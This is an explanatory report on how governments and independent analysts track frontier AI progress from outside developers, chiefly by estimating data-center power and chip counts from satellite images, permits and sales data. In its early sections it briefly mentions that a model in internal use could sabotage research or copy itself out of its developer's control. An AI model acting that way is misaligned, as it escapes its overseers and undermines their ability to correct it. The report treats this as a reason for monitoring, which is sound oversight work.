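# Government and independent monitoring of frontier AI progress from outside the developers

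## What outside observers are trying to see

Outside monitoring of frontier AI means tracking how fast the most capable AI systems are improving, without relying on private data or special access from the companies that build them. Governments, research groups, think tanks and firms that sell analysis to investors all do this. Some study things a company cannot easily hide, such as the size of its data centers. Others test released models, or read what companies and their staff publish or accidentally reveal. The practical question is how much warning this work would give of a sudden jump in ability, especially one that happens inside a company before any release.

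### Frontier models and what goes into them

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that the same model can do tasks as different as writing code, answering questions about law and summarizing a report. Definitions of "frontier" vary. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reserves the term for models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A one-year margin is easy enough to apply to publicly available models but harder to apply to the whole field, because the best model in existence may be one that only its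 developer has used.

Building such a model takes chips, electricity, data, research ideas and skilled staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts their cost for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. It usually needs less computing and more human labor.

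In AI, "compute" means both the processing capacity of the chips and the number of operations a job uses. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip) and working at 40% of its rating. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who can estimate the number of chips, their type and the length of the run can do the same calculation, though errors in each estimate will carry through to the result.

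The other inputs are harder to see. Large-scale computing needs big clusters of hardware, which people can find and count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. A research idea kept inside a company may leave no trace until a model that uses it appears. Staff fall somewhere in between, because companies advertise jobs and people change employers in public.

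### The time between training and release

A model has its abilities once it has been trained, but the developer releases it later or not at all. In the meantime, the developer tests and adjusts the model, adds safeguards and often uses it on its own projects. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put this period at weeks or months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

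According to *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026. The report appeared six weeks later, on April 7. Anthropic decided against general release, mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

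Developers have other reasons to hold a model back. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. A model that speeds up its owner's research is more useful to the owner while competitors lack it. Releasing it also exposes the owner to distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the released model's outputs. Participants cited the pressure to earn money from the model, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting as obstacles to secrecy.

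Twenty people's guesses are weak evidence on their own, but companies have since taken up the question themselves. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

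*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this matters to outside observers. A public release brings user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals, and that outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose. This is slightly overstated, because an internal model still runs on chips that draw power, and the staff who use it sometimes talk, as more than two dozen sources did to Mills. But these signals are weak, and none of them lets an outsider try the model.

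*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. Observers who start monitoring a model only when it is released may therefore miss these dangers.

### Four levels of access

How much an outside observer can learn about a model depends heavily on their access to it. Access falls into four levels. Each level describes the relation between one observer and one model, so the same model can be open to one observer and closed to another at the same time.

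With *no access*, the observer cannot use the model and receives only what the developer makes public. The observer relies on indirect evidence, such as satellite images of building sites, trade records, research papers, job advertisements, leaks and, for some governments, secret intelligence. A leaked memo belongs at this level even though its contents are private, because the developer did not supply it and the reader still cannot use the model.

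*Public access* begins when anyone can use the model, free or for a fee. Users usually send requests over the internet to a copy that the developer runs, and the developer can limit or withdraw the service. If the model is open-weight, the developer also publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. For example, a government laboratory can test DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on its own machines without DeepSeek's help or permission.

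Public access can still show less than a model can do. Anthropic later released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who tests Fable 5 on a blocked task learns about the safeguard but little about the underlying model's abilities.

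*Voluntary access* is what a developer chooses to give outside evaluators before or beyond public release, such as an early copy of a model, internal data or staff time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organizations, to test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators can see more with such access, but the developer sets the terms. Some testers told the news site Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they once had, and testers often shared a single, capped connection. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, on testers' dependence on developers: "you have to stay on their good side."

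*Compelled access* covers what the law requires a developer to hand over. Kwon and Casper describe how California's SB 53, for example, requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models, which outsiders now largely have to guess.

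Outside monitoring means work done with no access or with public access. Voluntary and compelled access are included for comparison because they help show what an outsider misses.

### Capacity, ability and speed

An outside observer may want to know what a company could build, what it has already built, or how quickly its models are improving. People often treat these as one question, but they require different evidence, and the answer to one can change without the others changing.

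A developer's capacity to build frontier models depends mostly on compute, so estimates of its chips and electricity are direct evidence of that capacity. They are a looser guide to what its models can do. A company may use its chips mainly to serve customers and train little. It may also get better results from the chips it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from model size alone.

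Outside observers measure the abilities models already have by testing them, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. One widely used benchmark, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The score will overstate the model's ability if the questions were in its training data, and understate it if the tester did a poor job of drawing out the model's best work.

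Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and it covers the wording of the request, the tools the model may use and the computing budget for each answer. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system that answered a riddle immediately said "a sugar cube", while one that first worked through several candidates found the right answer, a coffee bean. If a model can work either way, a tester who allowed only quick answers would record a failure that a larger computing budget would have prevented. Developers' safety policies call for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Outsiders have to attempt this with the public version of the model and usually with much less money.

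To tell how fast AI is progressing, outside observers need at least two dated measurements of ability. The dates are a weak point because observers usually date a model by its release. If every model is released three months after training ends, a chart of release dates shows the true pace three months late. But if the delay grows from three months to nine, the chart shows a slowdown that didn't happen.

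### Surprises, false alarms and lead time

A capability gain is an increase in what the best existing model can do on a specified kind of task. It happens when a model first has the ability, whether or not anyone outside the developer knows.

A surprise is a gain that comes sooner, or turns out larger, than a particular watcher expected, and that upsets the watcher's plans. This definition follows *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), which requires that a development unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions and force a major response. Timing alone can make an advance a surprise. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but the test of August 1949 came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had predicted. The definition has to name the watcher because the same advance can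 surprise some people and not others, so it is not much use to ask whether "the world" saw it coming. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shocked American policymakers but, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, not most AI researchers.

A false alarm is a warning of a gain that does not arrive in the stated time. Deciding which warnings qualify is hard. In *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how governments anticipate crises, Ikani (2025) observes that people label warnings "successes" or "failures" afterwards, often without saying what standard they are applying. She also cites a long-recognized paradox that a successful warning can look like a false alarm because it gave leaders time to prevent what it described. With AI progress, secrecy is the more likely problem. If an analyst warns in March of a large gain by June, and none has been made public by then, the analyst looks wrong but may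 have been right, because a company could already be running the model internally.

Lead time is the interval between a dated warning and the event it warned of. The period of internal use complicates this measure too, because the event could be either when employees can start using the model or when the developer reports on it. Anyone giving a lead time therefore has to specify which event they mean. For example, a warning about Mythos Preview issued on March 10, 2026 would have had a lead time of plus four weeks if measured to Anthropic's report on the model, or minus two weeks if measured to the date employees could start using it.

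A warning that arrives before an event may still leave too little time to act. Ikani draws on earlier work on the Vietnam War to describe a critical point after which a warning loses value, because governments need time to pass a message upward and then act on it. The last messages about Pearl Harbor arrived on the morning of the attack, when it may have been too late for effective military action. Warnings can also come too early to interest busy officials, which Langan Riekhof and Lin give as one reason leaders are surprised by things experts had told them about.

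### The watchers

Intelligence agencies collect secret information, such as intercepted communications and reports from human sources, and combine it with publicly available material. One of their standard methods, called indications and warning, separates the signs that would point to a threat from documented evidence that those signs have appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes using this method to watch for AI systems slipping out of human control.

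Government testing institutes measure what models can do, with particular attention to dangerous skills. The two most relevant here are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's civilian testing body, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test some models before release by agreement with the developers and can test released models without an agreement.

Epoch AI and METR both track trends in AI progress. Epoch AI gathers public data on compute, data centers and benchmark scores. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans, and sometimes uses access granted by developers.

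Think-tank observatories track papers, patents, investment and policy for government readers. The Hoover Institution's Tech Futures Lab, the source of Langan Riekhof and Lin's framework, does related work on technology in general.

Commercial analysts estimate chip shipments, construction schedules and company spending for investors and suppliers. Their customers pay for the detail, so much of it is not public.

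## Estimating data center capacity from satellite images, permits and power equipment

Large numbers of AI chips need large buildings, a lot of electricity and extensive cooling equipment, and outsiders can use these to estimate how much compute a data center holds. Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers is the best-documented such attempt. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes its launch with 13 American sites. By late November 2026, the database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity their computers can draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of a million American homes.

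Researchers can observe construction and cooling equipment fairly directly. They infer the amount of electricity from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the electricity, so the estimates become less certain at each step.

### Finding and recognizing a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually start with leads from company announcements, news stories, social media and other people's databases, then look for the site in satellite images. A New York Times story, for instance, led them to look for Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They scanned images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search can also turn up other sites, as when the researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio and found data centers belonging to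 Microsoft and to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are usually boxes topped with fans, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the building's sides. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is typically an open gray slab with electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside its own building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a huge building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

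The amount of cooling also helps distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, because modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and so need more cooling. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this test to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, China. The campus has nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers. They concluded that the northern buildings probably held no powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate.

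Satellite images are better for confirming a suspected data center than for finding an unknown one. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, even very large data halls may look too generic for an analyst to spot without knowing roughly where to look. A site that has not appeared in news stories, filings or online gossip could therefore go unnoticed for some time, even if its owner made no effort to hide it.

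### Dating construction

Once researchers have a data center's exact location, they build a timeline from old and new images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, at about ten meters per pixel, often enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and clouds can block the view.

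Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the start of land clearing at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, to November 2021 and the opening of the first building to April 2024. The opening date is an inference from the state of construction. By then, the roof had been on for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five.

A finished building may still be empty, so researchers look for signs of activity. At Huawei's campus, Cottier and Bye noticed colored "ghosts" around some cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Another image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* record also draws on parked cars and a crane still standing over one building. For a building with no such signs yet, the researchers found a local government notice from September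 2026 about its completion filing and allowed three more months for servers to be installed.

Epoch AI sometimes also uses drone video and thermal images. Thermal images could become more useful because a running data center gives off heat even when nothing on the outside moves, though the heat would not reveal what the machines are computing. The satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, its 3.5-meter resolution should show useful heat patterns from buildings. SatVu promotes such images as direct evidence of activity by day and night, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of SatVu satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

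### What permits add

Permits often show what a company plans to build before it appears in satellite images. Data centers in the United States normally need air quality permits because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications to burn natural gas on site may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Total generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power demand, but Epoch AI notes that it is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centers install much less backup capacity than they would need to run at full power.

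Companies can also enlarge or shrink a project after filing for it, or pause it, as Microsoft did in January 2025 with the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Some local governments put few documents online, which limits what outsiders can read.

Outsiders trying to anticipate AI progress can often see a large increase in a company's compute coming a year or more ahead, because data centers are slow to build. Among the sites in the database at its launch, Epoch AI found that going from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power took between 1 and 3.6 years. The fastest case was a projection by the AI company xAI, which planned to build its Colossus 2 data center, on the edge of Memphis, in 12 months.

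### From cooling equipment to electrical power

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so analysts can use a building's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says his team focuses on cooling because direct information about power is often scarce.

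Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. Researchers count the units at a site and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a factor slightly above 1 that accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. To get the facility's total power, researchers multiply IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness. Epoch AI's default for this is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

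The Omaha site provides a rare test of the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equals one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. So:

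144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which strongly supports the fan-counting step at that site, but both measure cooling capacity, not IT power. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so with Google's default factor of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. An analyst who had only the fan count and the standard formula would therefore have estimated more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each building in Omaha. Spare towers, or towers that run well below their nominal rating, might explain the difference.

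### From power to chips

The next formula turns IT power into a number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the parts of an AI server other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses a combined value of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from an Nvidia system.

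Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and contains only Nvidia H100 chips, which draw 700 watts each. With a combined overhead factor of 1.74, each chip accounts for 700 × 1.74 = 1,218 watts, so the building holds about 100,000,000 / 1,218 ≈ 82,000 chips.

Different chips do different amounts of work, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = performance / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

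Performance here is the number of chips multiplied by the peak operations each can do per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. An H100's peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and half that, about 10¹⁵, with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet advertises 3.958 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that most training runs don't use. An analyst who forgot to halve the advertised figure for another Nvidia chip would overestimate that site's compute by a factor of two.

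If the 82,000 chips in the example were Nvidia's newer B200s instead of H100s, they would count as about 205,000 H100-equivalents, because Cottier and Bye rate each B200 at roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. They rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76.

Researchers therefore need to know which chips are inside, which images don't show. Sometimes the owner discloses this. 404 Media reported Epoch AI's estimate that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2. Epoch AI based this estimate partly on posts by Elon Musk and partly on the state of the site's gas turbines. More often, Epoch AI starts from its estimates of which chips each company had bought and assumes they go into use about three months after sale.

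In Omaha, the compute estimates depend far more on the assumed chip than on the cooling. Epoch AI puts every building there at 79 MW. It estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which opened in mid-2026, has 111,000. A fifth building, expected in 2028, would have about 400,000. Compute per building rises tenfold with no change in power because Epoch AI assumes that the newer buildings will have much more efficient chips. An owner who replaced the old chips in an existing building could likewise greatly increase its compute without changing anything on the roof.

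### Errors and revisions

Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW.

Little evidence supports this range. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the largest error was originally larger, and the researchers adjusted the model partly using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate for sites outside that data.

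Researchers have more evidence for a few well-known sites. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI collected six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the whole site at 824 MW of IT power and about 1 million H100-equivalents.

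The Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows how estimates based on cooling equipment can fail. Epoch AI first mistook the site's equipment for evaporative towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the equipment was air-cooled. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's design pumps hot water to fins on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it. A fan of a given size removes much more heat when it helps water evaporate than when it only blows air, so fan size alone is misleading. The researchers might not have noticed the mistake if it had produced a plausible number.

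Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 in *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), but warned that the estimate was more speculative than most. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* listed 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW of total power using the default factor for a hyperscaler. The projected capacity was therefore roughly a fifth smaller and expected about half a year later.

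The cooling model does not work for some buildings. A standard AWS data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power, but for now it needs other evidence to estimate their capacity.

When it launched the database in November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites likely to pass 1 GW of total power in 2026. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. With the default overheads, all three exceeded 1 GW in total. The other two had not reached that level. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, had 636 MW of IT power in late November, and Meta's Prometheus was not among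 the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 473 MW. Getting three of five right a year ahead is respectable in an industry where projects often miss deadlines. Because Epoch AI also produced the later figures, the comparison tests its schedules but not its measurements.

### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

At launch, the database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the share at 44%, across 86 sites, in September 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world's total AI compute from its chip sales estimates, which have their own errors.

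Epoch AI's selection rules exclude much of the compute missing from its data. With some exceptions, Epoch leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It generally includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, although the threshold is lower outside the United States, and it counts planned sites only once construction has begun. Smaller data centers are harder to find, and together they could hold a great deal of compute.

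Coverage is probably better for the sites where a company could run its largest training jobs, because these tend to be the biggest and most widely reported. The 46% figure is therefore less worrying for detecting a very large training run than for estimating a company's total compute, including capacity it rents at many smaller sites.

### Checking company announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists study is narrower than Epoch AI's project. It mostly checks companies' announcements against dated images and leaves the power calculations to Epoch AI. The two are not fully independent, because the study's author also worked on Epoch AI's database.

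One of the study's cases is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days before that report shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

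The other case is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from an airplane in March and April 2025 showed 35. An outsider relying on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The same site shows how rough an estimate from power equipment can be. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of them 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst saw a third substation of about the same size and inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. Estimates this rough can distinguish a 300 MW site from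 a 1 GW one, but can't detect a modest expansion.

### SemiAnalysis's commercial model

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and AI infrastructure, covers more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies in its *Datacenter Industry Model*, with forecasts to 2032. The firm combines property records, permits and satellite images with documents it gets through freedom of information requests. It also uses computer vision software to interpret images and estimate the size and progress of sites. Customers receive an Excel workbook with quarterly updates.

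*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) includes an example of how this work exposes delays. In September 2025, an executive developing a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius claimed that the full 50 MW building was almost ready. That month, SemiAnalysis saw only enough chillers (refrigeration units for the cooling water) for 25 MW being installed on the roof. The remaining chillers were still not in place in mid-December.

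SemiAnalysis's New Mexico example relies on paperwork. The cloud company Oracle planned to power a campus there with two gas plants, each just under the limit of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and turned to fuel cells, but these needed a new gas pipeline, which then could no longer get quick federal approval. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

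Knuhtsen and colleagues use such cases to argue against trackers that rely on announcements. Bloomberg had cited an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. But they were advertising a product, and they chose which successes to describe. Outsiders can't check the rest of the model without buying it, while Epoch AI publishes its formulas and its record for each site.

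Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis do not always agree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI had New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Their figures for obscure sites deserve more caution, because these two specialist teams differed this much about one of the most closely watched data centers in the world despite having access to much the same public evidence.

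### Tenants, workloads and models

Even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity would not show who is using it. AI developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the terms for a given building are often secret. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* record mentions two new buildings under construction whose tenant the researchers do not know. Filings do not always resolve this, since a company can file through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. The company behind the New Mexico pipeline agreement, for example, was Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think probably belongs to Oracle.

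SemiAnalysis sells estimates of how much capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use in each building, divided between training and inference (running finished models for users). None of the evidence it lists, such as permits, power records and satellite images, would show that division directly, so SemiAnalysis must deduce much of it or get information from people in the industry.

The same chips and cooling equipment can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run an internal model on the company's own research. Owners can also divide a site among many jobs, and the buildings that Epoch AI groups as one data center may not share a network. Capacity also doesn't show actual use, since average power consumption is typically 60–80% of the maximum, according to Epoch AI. An outsider may therefore know that a company could have used a site for a very large training run without knowing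 whether it did.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and actual power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from them. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists defends images as evidence of construction and rough capacity but agrees that they do not measure compute or activity inside a data center. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about chips, where Epoch AI still depends mainly on sales data and disclosures.

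Estimates of data center capacity don't show how that capacity is used. This is their main weakness for detecting a sudden jump in AI ability, because a better training method may need no new chips. A satellite image of the relevant data center on the day Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview would probably have looked the same as one from the day before.

### China and other countries

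The method was developed on American sites, and some of its best evidence is unavailable elsewhere. In September 2026, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization based on the data, attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources and warns against treating it as a measure of where the compute is.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. It notes that ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and does not file the annual reports that American investors rely on, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. SemiAnalysis's own count, from more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW. This covers data centers of all kinds, many with high vacancy, so it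 is not an estimate of AI compute. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the capacity, nearly all of it rented, which makes identifying tenants an especially serious problem.

Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies also routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under 12 months. An observer who first notices a site when the roof goes on may therefore have only a few months before it opens.

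Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment at Huawei's Horinger campus to estimate 286 MW of IT power across four buildings. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, and Epoch AI put their power at 170 MW after allowing for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay before the chips went into use. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

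The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but it still supports Cottier and Bye's main conclusion that the Horinger campus has far less compute than the largest American sites. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, and would have nearly eight times as much even at the highest estimate for Horinger. Cottier and Bye also searched China's other main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is useful evidence against a Chinese rival to Colossus 2 in those hubs, but the search could have missed a site elsewhere.

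Outsiders may depend on informed sources to learn about planned sites. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plans, reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. The same people said the company would use the chips to serve its models and had no current plans to train on them. Satellite images may eventually confirm the size of the building and its cooling, but they could not have shown the chip type or the intended use.

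Monitoring construction in China would miss the computing capacity that Chinese companies use abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that the largest of these companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that these companies rent from Western cloud providers. The buildings that house those chips may already be on Epoch AI's map, listed under other companies' names.

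## Counting chips and money to estimate what could be trained

Satellite images show data centers one at a time and miss many of the small ones. Analysts can also estimate chip numbers from the sales of the handful of companies that sell most of the world's AI chips. Dividing a company's revenue by the price of its chips gives a rough number sold, including chips in data centers that nobody has found. Working out who has the chips and how they are being used is harder.

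### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of estimates of how many AI chips have been sold. Nvidia, the largest seller, is the best documented, and it reports its data center revenue every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts the revenue from networking equipment and a little software, splits the rest among chip generations using executives' comments on earnings calls, and divides each generation's revenue by an average price from analysts and press reports. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to the Hopper generation, mostly H100s and the later H200s. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

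In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell is counted as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the model's combined total was about 7% below Huang's. Epoch AI had raised some of its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figures, so this was not a blind test.

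Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, take more guesswork. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, going by Broadcom's earnings calls, and Google probably bought about 90% of those, for roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates a price from what each TPU costs to make and Broadcom's profit margin:

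price = production cost / (1 − margin)

With a margin of 60%, a TPU that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU v7, which launched in late 2025, is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would have bought 50% more chips.

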